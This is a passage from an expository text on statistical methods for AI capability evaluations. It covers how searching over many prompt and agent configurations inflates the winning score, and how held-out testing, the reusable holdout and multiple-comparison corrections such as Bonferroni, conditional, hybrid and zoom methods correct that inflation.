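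UCB1 behaves much like uniform testing in a search this small. When a configuration has had 10 of the 200 runs, its bonus is √(2 ln 200/10), or about 103 percentage points, which outweighs most differences in score. The leader ends up with a few more runs than the others, which average out some of the luck in its score. A rule with a smaller bonus would concentrate runs on the leader sooner, at a greater risk of abandoning a good configuration after a bad start.

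Successive elimination runs every configuration a few times, drops the worst, and repeats with more runs for the survivors. The table uses sequential halving, which *Box Thirding* (2026) describes as a series of rounds that each drop the bottom half. With five rounds of about 40 runs, the 20 configurations get 2 runs each, the best 10 get 4 more, the best 5 get 8 more, the best 3 get 13 more and the last 2 get 20 more, so the winner has 47 runs in total.

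The winner's score can't be higher than the best score would have been if all 20 configurations had received 47 runs, which limits the inflation to about 13 points. Testing all 20 that many times would have taken 940 runs. If the evaluator used only the last round's 20 runs to choose between the two finalists and score the winner, the inflation would be about 6 points, because luck in the earlier rounds would no longer affect the score.

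When configurations differ, the saving comes with a risk of dropping a good one. Suppose one of the 20 has a true rate of 60%. It has a 16% chance of failing its first two runs, after which the evaluator would almost certainly drop it, whereas UCB1 would eventually return to it. Clinical researchers face the same problem in drop-the-loser trials, which abandon the less promising treatments partway through. According to *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, such trials overestimate the effects of treatments that continue and underestimate the effects of those that are dropped, by amounts that depend on the timing of the selection and on the unknown true effects. No method is best for every set of options, and *Box Thirding* cites a proof that uniform testing does better than each other method in at least one case.

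### The best observed score and the model's prediction

In Bayesian optimization, an evaluator often tries each configuration only once, so the best observed score can be as inflated as in uniform testing. But the statistical model also gives a predicted mean for the chosen configuration. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) lists the best predicted mean as one of the usual ways to pick the final configuration when scores are noisy.

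The simplest model treats the configurations as unrelated except that their true rates come from a common bell curve. Its predicted mean for a configuration is the average plus a fraction h² of the configuration's lead over that average, where h² is again the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences. If the true rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, h² is 0.32 after 10 runs each, and a configuration that scored 60% has a predicted mean of about 40%. The evaluator could report either figure. Models used in practice also draw on the scores of similar configurations, which can make the prediction more precise.

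If the model's assumptions are right, the predicted mean is right on average, even for the configuration the search picked. How the search chose its trials doesn't matter, because the prediction already accounts for every score that influenced those choices. But the assumptions may be wrong, and Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that the choice of starting assumptions, here the average and spread of the true rates, may matter especially after selection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which all the policies are equally good, yet a fitted model predicts a gain from the one it recommends.

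The noise estimate is easy to get wrong with pass-or-fail tasks, because the noise depends on the success rate but many models use a single noise level for all configurations. If most configurations almost always fail, with true rates around 5%, the fitted standard deviation will be about 22 points per run, less than half the correct value for a configuration at 30%. In the example, the model's h² then rises to 0.68 and the predicted mean to about 50%. Because this prediction is too high, the search will also run more trials on configurations similar to the lucky one. If the model included no noise, the predicted mean would equal the observed 60%.

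Too high a noise estimate causes the opposite error. With twice the correct standard deviation, the model's h² falls to 0.11 and its predicted mean to about 33%. A configuration that truly succeeds 60% of the time would get the same prediction, so the evaluator could miss a real capability. She can check the noise level by rerunning a few configurations, including some high scorers, and measuring how much each one's score varies between runs.

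Noise also affects the search while it is running. Many Bayesian optimization methods choose the next trial by its expected improvement, the average amount by which it should beat the best result so far. According to *A Corrected Expected Improvement Acquisition Function Under Noisy Observations* (2023), some methods use the highest noisy score as that best result, and others use the highest predicted mean. A lucky high score used this way makes every alternative look less promising, much as it does in a search that keeps only improvements. The predicted mean is less affected by luck but takes more computation.

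*Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021), a paper on designing clinical trials, uses the predicted mean to choose the final configuration. It does not treat any search result as a fair estimate of that configuration's performance, and recommends evaluating the configuration again, independently of the search.

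## Testing the chosen configuration on fresh data

The standard remedy for an inflated search score is to test the winning configuration again on new data. The evaluator searches in whatever way she likes, picks a configuration and freezes it, changing nothing further in the prompt, tools, agent program, settings or budget. She then runs it on data that had no part in the search or the choice, and reports the share of those runs that pass.

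Suppose one of the 20 equally good configurations won her search with 6 passes out of 10. She gives it 50 fresh runs and it passes 15, so its held-out score is 30%, half its search score. She can use a Wilson interval to show how uncertain the held-out score is. The interval contains every true rate p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed pass rate, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/50). Here it runs from about 19% to 44%. The same calculation on 6 passes out of 10 would give 31% to 83%, which excludes the true rate of 30%. That interval accounts for the small number of runs, but not for her having picked the luckiest of 20 configurations.

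### Why freezing makes the score unbiased

Once the search is over, the chosen configuration â is one particular configuration with one true success rate, μ(â). The fresh runs have no connection with the luck that made it win, so each of them succeeds with probability μ(â). Whatever happened in the search,

E[held-out score | search data] = μ(â).

To interpret the score from fresh runs, the evaluator doesn't need to know how many configurations she tried, how alike they were or when she stopped. These factors affect which configuration she chooses, but not how that configuration performs in later runs. They can bias the search score, however, because it counts the same runs that led her to choose the configuration.

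She can still bias this result. If she sees the 30%, improves the prompt, tests again on the same tasks and reports the better result, she is searching again. Repairing a broken tool halfway through the test causes the same problem, unless she then starts again on unused tasks. She should also decide the number of fresh runs in advance, because stopping when the score looks good would inflate it. She should not add the search runs to get a larger sample. Pooling 6 of 10 from the search with 15 of 50 from the fresh test gives 35%, and over many searches such pooled scores would be about 5 points too high.

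If she repeated the whole search many times and tested each winner once, the held-out scores would average θ(B), the expected fresh-data performance of the search procedure. A single held-out score is therefore also an unbiased estimate of θ(B), but the Wilson interval applies only to the configuration she froze and doesn't account for the possibility that another search would have returned a different one.

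### Fresh runs and fresh tasks

The evaluator can get fresh data by rerunning the winning configuration on the search tasks or by running it on new ones. Both methods remove the luck of the original runs from the score, but only new tasks also remove the effect of the configuration's fit to the search tasks.

Suppose the winning prompt includes a hint about badly configured database servers. The hint raises the success rate to 70% on networks with that fault, and the rate on all others is 28%. Four of the ten search tasks have the fault, compared with one in twenty tasks in the wider pool. The true success rate is therefore about 45% on the search tasks and about 30% on the wider pool. If the search score was 60%, about 15 points of it came from luck in the runs and 15 from the choice of tasks. Repeating the ten tasks many times would bring the average score to about 45%, which is still 15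 points above the rate on the wider pool.

If her question is about those ten tasks, 45% is the right answer. That can be a sensible question when each task matters in itself, for example when it reproduces a specific attack the evaluators fear. If the tasks are only a sample of what an attacker might try, she needs fresh tasks.

Fresh tasks also give a more precise answer for the same number of runs. With T tasks and m runs on each, the variance of the score is

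V_task/T + V_run/(Tm),

where V_task is the variance of the success rate from one task to another and V_run is the average variance between runs on the same task. More runs per task reduce only the second term. Suppose the configuration's average success rate is 30% and each kind of variance makes up half of the total. One run on each of 50 tasks gives a standard error of 6.5 points, but five runs on each of ten tasks give 11.2 points. The Wilson interval of 19% to 44% is therefore correct for 50 separate tasks, or for tasks that are all equally hard, and much too narrow for ten tasks of varying difficulty.

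Repeating the same tasks is still useful for measuring random variation between runs, which can occur even when evaluators expect none. Hu and Tang set their models to always choose the most likely next token, which should give the same answer every time. But the servers processed requests in varying batches, and on 600 grade-school maths problems, up to 9.8% of outcomes differed between two runs with the same instruction. Accuracy with that instruction ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%.

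Evaluators also have to check that the tasks are new. Hu and Tang split their question sets by identification number and later found 12 question texts on both sides of the split. Removing them did not change the conclusions, but a few near-copies would matter more in a set of 20 tasks. A task also stops being fresh if the search used it for feedback. Hu and Tang's main study used separate question sets to give the model that rewrote the instructions examples of failures, to choose between rewrites, and to calculate the held-out score.

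Newly written tasks may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so a drop in the winner's score can reflect both inflation and a change in difficulty. To separate the two, the evaluator can run the default configuration on both sets. If its score drops by 10 points, about 10 points of the winner's drop probably come from the harder tasks.

### How much of the budget to keep back

Using runs for confirmation leaves fewer for the search. Suppose the evaluator has 200 runs in total for 20 configurations, whose true rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points. She divides the search runs equally among the configurations and uses the rest to test the winner. The lower confidence bound in the last column is the lowest true rate consistent with the held-out data at a 5% error rate, calculated here as 1.64 standard errors below the average held-out score.

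| Runs kept for confirmation | Search runs per configuration | Winner's average true rate | Standard error of held-out score | Typical lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 41% | no held-out score | none |
| 40 | 8 | 40% | 7.7 points | 27% |
| 100 | 5 | 38% | 4.9 points | 30% |
| 160 | 2 | 36% | 3.8 points | 29% |

Holding back 40 runs lowers the quality of the winner by less than one point, a small loss in exchange for an uninflated score. Beyond that, the best split depends on the purpose. An evaluator who wants to show that the model can perform at or above some level gets the highest lower bound by holding back about half of the runs. One who wants to get as close as possible to the model's ceiling should use more of the runs for the search, although this leaves a less precise estimate of how good the result is. These figures assume normally distributed noise, which is a crude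 approximation with two runs per configuration.

### Confirming a shortlist

The configuration with the highest true rate may have been unlucky in the search, so an evaluator might retest the top three, not just the winner. If she gives each 50 fresh runs and reports the highest new score, she is again choosing among noisy scores, and a smaller winner's curse results. If all three have true rates of 30%, each new score has a standard error of 6.5 points, and the highest is expected to exceed the true rate by 0.85 standard errors, or about 5.5 points, compared with 28 points in the original search.

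Using a shortlist can still be worthwhile. With the spread of true rates used in the table and 10 search runs per configuration, the top scorer in the search has an average true rate of 41%. The winner among three confirmed finalists averages roughly 44%, but its confirmation score is roughly 4 points too high. To also report an unbiased score, the evaluator has to run the chosen finalist on another set of fresh data.

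Evaluators can make the same mistake without noticing, by checking the winner on tasks that helped to pick it. Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, built an AI agent with a component called a questioner, which decides what the agent should look up next. They used a program to rewrite the questioner's prompt and scored each version on complete runs of training tasks. The best version appeared to improve on the original by 87% on a set of tasks meant for breaking ties, but that set had also selected the winner. On 24 fresh tasks, the gain was 0.027. Its p-value was 0.49, so a difference at least that large would appear about half the time if the prompts were equally good. (The 87% seems to be a relative improvement and the 0.027 an absolute difference in score, so the two can't be subtracted.)

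They also found that the search had mainly been making the prompt longer. The candidates ranged from 425 to 683 tokens, and only the original prompt fitted the length limit that Levy and colleagues used to compare agents fairly. When they padded the original with meaningless text to the length of the winning prompt, it did as well as the winner. A held-out score shows whether a gain carries over to new data, but finding its cause takes a separate control like this one.

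Levy and colleagues then ran a second search with separate tasks for searching, picking the winner and testing it. They wrote down the rule for adopting a new prompt before there was a winner. The new winner scored 0.061 below the original, with an interval from −0.176 to +0.054, and they kept the original. The final test was fair, but it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.16 or more, so a real improvement half that size would probably have gone unnoticed.

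### Splitting the same tasks many times

The result of a single split into search tasks and held-out tasks depends on which tasks land in each set. An evaluator with a moderate number of tasks can split them repeatedly and average the results. Zhang and colleagues' SIREN method does this for a shortlist of configurations from an automated search.

1. The evaluator ends the search and freezes the shortlist. She takes a pool of tasks that the search did not use.
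2. She splits the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half, and scores every configuration on the scoring half.
3. She turns those scores into weights. A configuration with score s, between 0 and 1, gets a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), where τ is a setting that controls how strongly the weights favour high scorers.
4. She scores the configurations on the held-out half and takes the weighted average.
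5. She repeats steps 2 to 4 with new random splits, 10 in the main experiments, and averages the results.

For example, three configurations might score 40%, 35% and 30% on the scoring half and 36%, 37% and 31% on the held-out half. With τ = 1, the setting in the main experiments, the weights are 0.350, 0.333 and 0.317, and the weighted average of the held-out scores is 34.7%. An evaluator who picked the top scorer would report its held-out score of 36%.

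The splits reuse the same tasks, so the variation between splits doesn't show how much the result would change with new tasks. SIREN estimates that with a bootstrap, which randomly reweights the existing sample to imitate drawing a new one. SIREN first calculates how much each task contributes to the final estimate, both directly when the task is in the held-out half and indirectly when it is in the scoring half, where it shifts the weights. It then multiplies each task's deviation from the average contribution by a random number and adds up the results. It repeats this 2,000 times without another search, and the spread of the totals gives the confidence interval. Because each task gets the same random number in every comparison, the intervals can also cover differences between models or search budgets.

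The weights are soft because a strict choice is unstable when two configurations are nearly tied. A change in one task can then switch the winner, and the mathematics behind the interval no longer holds. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations of near-ties, nominal 95% intervals contained the right value only 89.8% of the time with a strict choice, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% with soft weights.

Soft weights also change the quantity being estimated. At τ = 1, that quantity is close to the plain average of the shortlist, which is not what an evaluator needs if she plans to use the top scorer. She could lower τ, but the weights would then behave more like a strict choice. At τ = 0.02, for example, a 10-point lead multiplies a configuration's weight by about 148.

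This choice of target explains most of the advantage that Zhang and colleagues report for SIREN over plain best-score reporting. When they compared each method with its own target, across 176 combinations of subject, search program, model and budget, the best score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24. In those experiments, SIREN and the best score on a separate pool estimated their own targets about equally well.

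The guarantees hold only if the shortlist is fixed and independent of the pool, the tasks are independent draws, and the pool is large, since the proofs describe what happens as it grows. The intervals treat the search as finished, so they don't account for how much its shortlist might vary on a rerun. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search for future work.

### Auditing a search that keeps improving itself

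Hu and Tang tested a simpler design on their instruction-rewriting loops, each of which used the same questions in every round to choose between rewrites. After 19 rounds, they ran the starting and current instructions on an audit set that the loop had never used for selection. They compared both the gain on the audit set and the gain measured by the loop with the gain on 300 other held-out questions.

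Each table cell gives the average error of the measured gain, in points, followed by the root-mean-square error. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error and describes the typical size of an error.

| How the gain was measured | Loop selects on 16 questions | Loop selects on 64 | Loop selects on 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own questions | +10.8 / 15.5 | +6.1 / 9.0 | +1.8 / 4.7 |
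| Audit with 16 questions | 0.0 / 10.7 | −0.3 / 11.9 | +0.1 / 12.3 |
| Audit with 64 questions | 0.0 / 5.7 | −0.1 / 6.3 | 0.0 / 6.7 |
| Audit with 128 questions | −0.1 / 4.4 | −0.1 / 4.9 | 0.0 / 5.1 |

For loops that selected on 16 questions, an audit with 64 removed the average error and cut the typical miss from 15.5 points to 5.7. It cost 128 evaluations, 64 for each instruction, which is a tenth of the 1,280 that the loop itself could use. That is a good return, although the true gain in those loops averaged only 6.2 points, so a single audited gain could still be almost entirely noise. Hu and Tang estimate that resolving gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. (Part of the remaining error comes from the 300 comparison questions, which are also a sample.)

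An unbiased score from fresh data can be less accurate than the biased score from the search. When the loop selected on 256 questions, its own estimate of the gain was 1.8 points too high on average, but its typical error was 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the 64-question audit. The 256-question set left little room for luck, while the audit was noisy because it was small. An evaluator who has already searched with hundreds of runs per configuration therefore needs a confirmation set of similar size to get a more accurate estimate.

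One can also confirm every step inside the loop, as Hu and Tang did with a rule called select-then-confirm. The loop picked the best of four rewrites on one half of its questions and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. With 16 questions, over four combinations of model and task with eight repeats each, this rule accepted 31 rewrites, of which 5 were harmful. Accepting any measured improvement led to 69 accepted rewrites, of which 19 were harmful.

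However, the final instructions were no better than those from the simpler rule. They scored 1.6 points lower on average, a difference well within the noise, and in one combination they were worse in all eight repeats. Each decision used 8 questions for choosing and 8 for confirming, so the loop probably rejected real improvements along with harmful changes. Confirming each step didn't make the score trustworthy either. Because every round reused the same 16 questions, the final score on them was still 10 to 18 points above the held-out score, compared with 13 to 20 for the simpler rule.

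### How a held-out set wears out

The proof that a held-out score is unbiased assumes that nobody has used the held-out tasks to make a choice. Suppose the evaluator tests her winner on 50 held-out tasks, is disappointed, and searches again, repeating this until she has tested 20 winners on the same 50 tasks. If every configuration has a true rate of 30%, the highest of the 20 held-out scores will average about 42%, because choosing the highest score makes the held-out tasks part of the search.

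The damage is worse when the evaluator combines what she learns from several tests. For example, someone who knows none of the answers to a 100-question yes-or-no exam could submit 100 randomly filled-in sheets and learn only the total score of each. The best sheet would score about 62%. He could do better by reversing every sheet that scored below 50%, then answering each question by majority vote among the sheets. Each sheet would now be right slightly more often than wrong, so the majority vote would score about 79%, although he would still get 50% on a new exam. A program that tunes an AI agent by keeping and recombining small improvements to its prompt can raise its score through luck in a similar way.

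The number of questions one can safely ask of a data set therefore depends on whether earlier answers shape later questions. According to *The Generic Holdout*, this number may grow exponentially with the number of items, n, if someone fixes all the questions in advance, but it grows only in proportion to n if each question can depend on earlier answers. With a more careful method of answering, it can grow in proportion to n².

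*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced such a method, an algorithm called Thresholdout. The evaluator can see everything about her search tasks but learns about the held-out tasks only through the algorithm's answers. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives the details. Once a threshold, an amount of random noise and a budget are set, the algorithm handles each configuration as follows.

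1. It compares the configuration's score on the search tasks with its score on the held-out tasks.
2. If the gap is below the threshold, after some noise, it returns the search score. The evaluator learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out score with a little noise added and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

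With a threshold of 10 points, an evaluator whose configuration scored 42% on the search tasks and 38% on the held-out tasks would receive a score of 42%. If the configuration scored 60% and 31%, she would receive something like 33% and use one unit of her budget. She uses budget only when her search has overfitted, so she can check many configurations that generalise well.

The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing facts about any one person. If replacing a single held-out task would hardly change the answers, they can't contain much information about that task, and the evaluator can't fit her configuration to it. According to IBM Research (2015), the team proved that an analysis with this property also gives statistically valid findings. For n held-out tasks, noise σ and budget B, replacing one task changes the probability of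 any set of answers by a factor of at most e^(2B/(σn)). With noise of 5 points (σ = 0.05) and a budget of 5, that factor is about 1.04 for 5,000 tasks, which is a strong guarantee, but about 55 for 50 tasks, which is too large to offer useful protection.

The Ladder algorithm of Blum and Hardt (2015) reveals even less information. They designed it for machine learning competitions, in which teams submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public ranking. The ranking has to be accurate only about each team's best entry so far, so the algorithm doesn't need to report the scores of other entries. It publishes a new score, rounded, only when an entry beats the team's best score so far by more than a set margin. Otherwise the team sees its old best score again.

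If the margin is 5 points and the best score so far is 40%, an entry that scores 43% leaves the displayed score at 40%. An entry that scores 47% moves it to 45%, and the next entry would need more than 50% to change it again. With this rule, the 100 random sheets would be nearly useless to the exam-taker, because almost all of them would return the same number. Blum and Hardt found that the Ladder withstood deliberate attacks and also worked well on real submissions to a contest on the competition website Kaggle.

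Both methods need large held-out sets. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the Ladder needs roughly M/ε³ tasks to keep its error below ε when one participant holds M accounts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, keeping the error below 5 points takes about 8,000 tasks per account. Several teams in one company that test on the same held-out tasks and share what they learn are much like one participant with several accounts.

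### When tasks are few and costly

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities seldom have thousands of tasks. Specialists have to build each practice network or laboratory problem, a single run can use millions of tokens, and evaluators often can't borrow tasks from public collections, because the model may have seen the solutions in training. If an evaluator has 20 such tasks and uses 10 for the search, 3 passes on the 10 held-out tasks give a Wilson interval from 11% to 60%. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way would take about 80 fresh tasks, and 5 points either way about 320.

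She can test on all 20 tasks by swapping the halves. She searches on the first 10 and tests the winner on the other 10, then does the reverse and averages the two held-out scores. The two searches may return different configurations, so the average describes her search procedure rather than any one configuration. Swapping also requires two complete searches.

Another option is to search on similar but cheaper tasks, such as public hacking exercises, and save the expensive ones for a single confirmation. The held-out score is unbiased for the frozen configuration, but a configuration tuned on easy exercises may work poorly on realistic networks. A low score could therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the search missed a configuration that would have shown it. If the evaluator then searches further, she can no longer treat those tasks as held out.

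An evaluator can always repeat runs on the same few tasks, and for some tasks this answers the most important question. Luck can turn a 30% success rate into a 60% score, but if the scoring is sound, it can't get a model through a long attack that the model is incapable of completing. A single success on a long attack therefore shows that the model can do it, however many configurations the evaluator tried first, and fresh runs then show how reliably. To estimate the success rate on other tasks of the same kind, an evaluator who can't spare any tasks for confirmation has to use them all in the search and correct the winning score by calculation.

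## Correcting for the number of configurations tried

Suppose an evaluator has no tasks left for a fresh test and only has data from the search, in which she ran 20 configurations 10 times each and the best one passed 6 runs. She can't take the luck out of that score, but she can calculate a lower confidence bound, which is how low the winner's true success rate might plausibly be given that she picked it from 20 configurations. A best guess at the true rate requires shrinkage instead.

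### Dividing the error rate

For a single configuration chosen in advance, she can find the bound by trying out possible true rates. If the true rate is p, the chance of 6 or more passes in 10 runs is

Σ C(10, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 6 to 10.

This chance is 4.7% when p is 30% and reaches 5% when p is a fraction of a point higher. At a 5% error rate, 6 passes rule out any lower p, so the lower bound is about 30%.

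That calculation doesn't account for the search. If all 20 configurations have a true rate of 30%, the best-scoring one passes 6 or more runs in 62% of searches. In each of those searches the bound is above the true rate, which should happen only 5% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of configurations, K. Here K is 20, so each configuration gets an error rate of 5%/20, or 0.25%. The corrected lower bound is about 17%, the true pass rate at which the chance of 6 or more passes is 0.25%. If each of the 20 bounds fails at most 0.25% of the time, the chance that any of them fails is at most 20 × 0.25%, or 5%. When none fails, the winner's bound holds, whichever configuration won. In the example, the corrected bound exceeds the true rate only if the winner passes 8 or more runs, which happens in about 3% of searches.

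| Configurations tried | Error rate for each | Lower bound after 6 passes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 5 | 1% | 22% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 8% |

K, the number of configurations tried, has to include every configuration that could have won, even drafts the evaluator abandoned after a few runs. If she counts only the five she kept, the corrected lower bound is 22% instead of 17%. The bound falls slowly as K grows, and the correction lowers it less when each configuration has more runs. With 100 runs for each of 20 configurations and a winner at 39%, the uncorrected bound is about 31% and the corrected one about 26%. In safety decisions, lowering the bound makes a false alarm less likely but a missed capability more likely.

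Holm's method refines Bonferroni for an evaluator who wants to make claims about several configurations, such as which of the 20 have a true rate above 10%. For each configuration, she calculates a p-value, the chance of a score at least that high if the true rate were only 10%. She compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The winner's p-value is still compared with 5%/20, so Holm's method can help with claims about the other configurations but does not raise the lower bound on the winner's true rate.

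### Scores that rise and fall together

The Bonferroni correction adds up each bound's chance of failure, which overstates the chance that at least one fails if several can fail in the same search. Configurations tested on the same tasks share part of their error, so their bounds often fail together and the correction is larger than necessary.

The correction depends on the largest error among the K scores. With 20 independent scores, the bound has to be about 2.8 standard errors below the winning score, compared with 1.6 for a single configuration. This distance falls only to 2.65 if the configurations share half of their noise variance, and to about 2.2 if they share 90%.

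An evaluator can estimate the distribution of the largest error with a bootstrap:

1. She draws a new set of tasks at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and uses the same draw for every configuration so that their scores stay correlated.
2. She recalculates each configuration's score and subtracts its original score.
3. She divides each difference by that configuration's standard error and records the largest result.
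4. She repeats this a few thousand times and finds the value that the largest result exceeds only 5% of the time.

She then sets the bound that many standard errors below the winning score. This works well with hundreds of tasks and badly with ten. A configuration that failed all ten of its tasks scores zero in every resample too, so the bootstrap estimates no uncertainty in its score.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs for differences. Without a correction, at least one test found a false difference in 19.2% of simulations, compared with about 26% expected for six independent tests. With Bonferroni the rate was 4.2%, so the correction was only slightly stricter here than the intended 5%.

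### Bounds for the winner alone

The Bonferroni correction covers all 20 bounds, though the evaluator plans to report only one. Statisticians have developed several methods that focus on the highest-scoring configuration, and these differ in how they handle a close runner-up.

The conditional method measures how surprising the winning score is, given that this configuration won. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) reduces it to a simple rule. To show that the winner's true rate exceeds some threshold, its p-value must be at most 5% of the runner-up's (the second smallest). This is because, if the winner's true rate were exactly at the threshold, its p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the runner-up's. If the winner's p-value is 0.001 and the runner-up's is 0.5, the ratio is 0.002 and the winner passes. If the runner-up's is 0.01, the ratio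 is 0.1 and the winner fails, although a Bonferroni correction for 20 configurations would pass the winner in both cases.

Sood's rule sets the lower bound at the true rate for which a score as high as the winner's would be one-twentieth as likely as a score as high as the runner-up's. If the two scores are close, this bound is extremely low. With 20 equally good configurations at 30% and 10 runs each, two or more tie for first in about 43% of searches, and a plain version of the method then gives a lower bound of zero. The rule assumes independent scores, although the approach extends to some correlated data. Sood also shows that the rule can beat the simultaneous correction only if some of the losers are clearly below the threshold.

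Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey proposed the hybrid method in *Inference on Winners* (2024) to stop the bound from falling too low. The evaluator first uses a small part of the error rate, perhaps a tenth, for a simultaneous correction over all the configurations. She then applies the conditional method with the rest, assuming that the first intervals contain the true scores, so the bound can never fall below the one from the first step. The errors in the scores must be roughly bell-shaped, and the evaluator has to know or estimate how they vary together.

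Another approach, from *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024), applies a Bonferroni-type correction only to configurations that could plausibly have won, using a small part of the error rate to rule out the others. For two independent scores and a 90% interval, it counts both as plausible winners unless they differ by more than about 7.9 standard errors. If the gap is smaller, the interval extends 1.95 standard errors on either side of the winning score, as it would with an ordinary correction for two scores. If the gap is larger, the interval extends 1.67, compared with 1.64 with no correction. A refined version is never wider than the simultaneous method it starts from, and it can work without assuming a bell curve.

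The zoom correction, from Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, removes the need to split the error rate in advance. It checks which combinations of true rates fit all the scores, and allows a wide margin of error to configurations far behind the best. These then use up almost none of the error rate, which leaves nearly all of it for the contenders. A simplified version works down from the worst configuration:

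1. The evaluator calculates the Bonferroni margin for all the configurations still in the list.
2. If the worst one trails the winner by more than four times that margin, she removes it and subtracts a tiny amount from the error rate.
3. She repeats this until the worst remaining configuration is close enough to stay, and uses the margin for those that are left.

Suppose she has tried 100 configurations with 1,000 runs each. Five score around 30%, and the other 95 are broken and score near zero. The broken ones trail by about 20 standard errors, so she removes them all, which reduces the margin for a 90% interval from 3.3 standard errors to 2.3. The method allows any dependence between the scores, provided she has a valid error bound for each one. Under mild conditions, the same interval also covers the highest true rate among the configurations tried. Bonferroni's lower bound for the winner,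 when it holds, is also a lower bound on that highest rate, because the winner's true rate can't exceed it.

The table shows how many standard errors below the winning score each method puts its lower bound. The figures are for 20 configurations with independent, bell-shaped errors, where the other 19 all trail the winner by the same gap. Each figure is the lower end of a 90% interval, which without correction is the same as a 95% lower bound. The hybrid method uses a tenth of the error rate in its first step.

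| Winner's lead, in standard errors | Uncorrected | Bonferroni | Conditional | Hybrid | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 12 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

All the methods except Bonferroni move back towards the uncorrected bound when the winner is far enough ahead, but the lead required varies a lot. The conditional and hybrid methods nearly reach that bound with a lead of 3 standard errors. The zoom correction needs a lead of more than 11 standard errors, which is over 50 percentage points with 100 runs per configuration and rates around 30%. The hybrid method and locally simultaneous inference never quite reach the uncorrected bound because they have already used part of their error rate.

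For most small evaluations, the zoom correction gives the same lower bound as Bonferroni. It helps when there are many runs and many candidates that are clearly worse than the best. Zrnic and Fithian applied it to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous language models. When they compared models by win rate, a full Bonferroni-type correction left nine models that might have been the best, and the zoom correction left six.

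### Comparing the widths

An interval centred on the winning score is centred too high, because that score is inflated. In the example, a symmetric interval that reaches from the average winning score of 58% back to 30% also extends to 86%, and its upper half is unnecessary. In *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this approach infer-and-widen and test how much precision it loses.

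One simulation compared two intervals for the winner's true value when many equally good options are scored and random noise is added to the scores before picking a winner. The infer-and-widen interval was a standard interval around the winner's original score, made wider. The other came from data fission, which uses the noisy copy of the data to choose the winner and then calculates what the original data can still reveal, given that copy. The data fission intervals were much narrower for every number of options and every noise level tried. On average they were even narrower than an "oracle" interval, the narrowest one centred on the winner's score that could achieve the same coverage, which can't be calculated in practice because it requires the true values. The comparison puts infer-and-widen methods at a disadvantage, since the winner's score is most inflated when all the options are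 equal, and it doesn't measure how much the added noise worsens the choice of winner.

Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, try to keep that loss small. Their method picks the winner at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with the score, so it nearly always picks a configuration at or near the top. Because the evaluator knows these probabilities exactly, she can correct for the selection without working out every way the winner could have won. She sets the amount of randomness by choosing how much observed score she is willing to give up on average.

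In their example with bell-shaped data, intervals from the conditional method were 496.2% longer than the new ones, or about six times as long. Splitting the data in half gave intervals closer in length to the new ones but led to clearly worse winners. The zoom correction's intervals were also longer than the new method's. These results come from one simulated example by the method's own developers. An evaluator also has to plan to use the method in advance, because she can't use it after picking the top scorer in the ordinary way.

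Bakshi and colleagues also distinguish two guarantees. Bonferroni, the hybrid method and the zoom correction guarantee that the interval will be right in 95% of searches, averaged over whichever configurations win. The conditional methods guarantee that it will be right in 95% of the searches that a given configuration wins. A weak configuration that wins only occasionally does so because of an unusually lucky score, and in those searches an interval with only the averaged guarantee may be wrong far more than 5% of the time, as the zoom correction's was in their simulation. The averaged guarantee is enough for an evaluator who wants to know how good her search's winners are, but not for one who wants to make a claim about configuration A because A won.

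### When the search writes its own candidates

All the methods so far assume that the list of configurations is fixed before any are scored. In an adaptive search, earlier scores influence which configurations are tried later, so the configurations the evaluator tried may be a small fraction of those she might have tried if the scores had been different.

If every new configuration runs on fresh tasks, the Bonferroni correction still works. However she came to write a configuration, its bound fails with a probability of at most 5%/K given the earlier results, so the probability that any of the K bounds fails is at most 5%. She has to set a maximum for K in advance and fix the number of runs for each configuration.

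If she sets no maximum, she can give the kth configuration a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of the error rate. The shares add up to at most one however many configurations she tries. The first configuration gets an error rate of 2.5%, but the twentieth gets about 0.012%, so a score of 6 out of 10 on the twentieth has a lower bound of about 10% instead of 17%.

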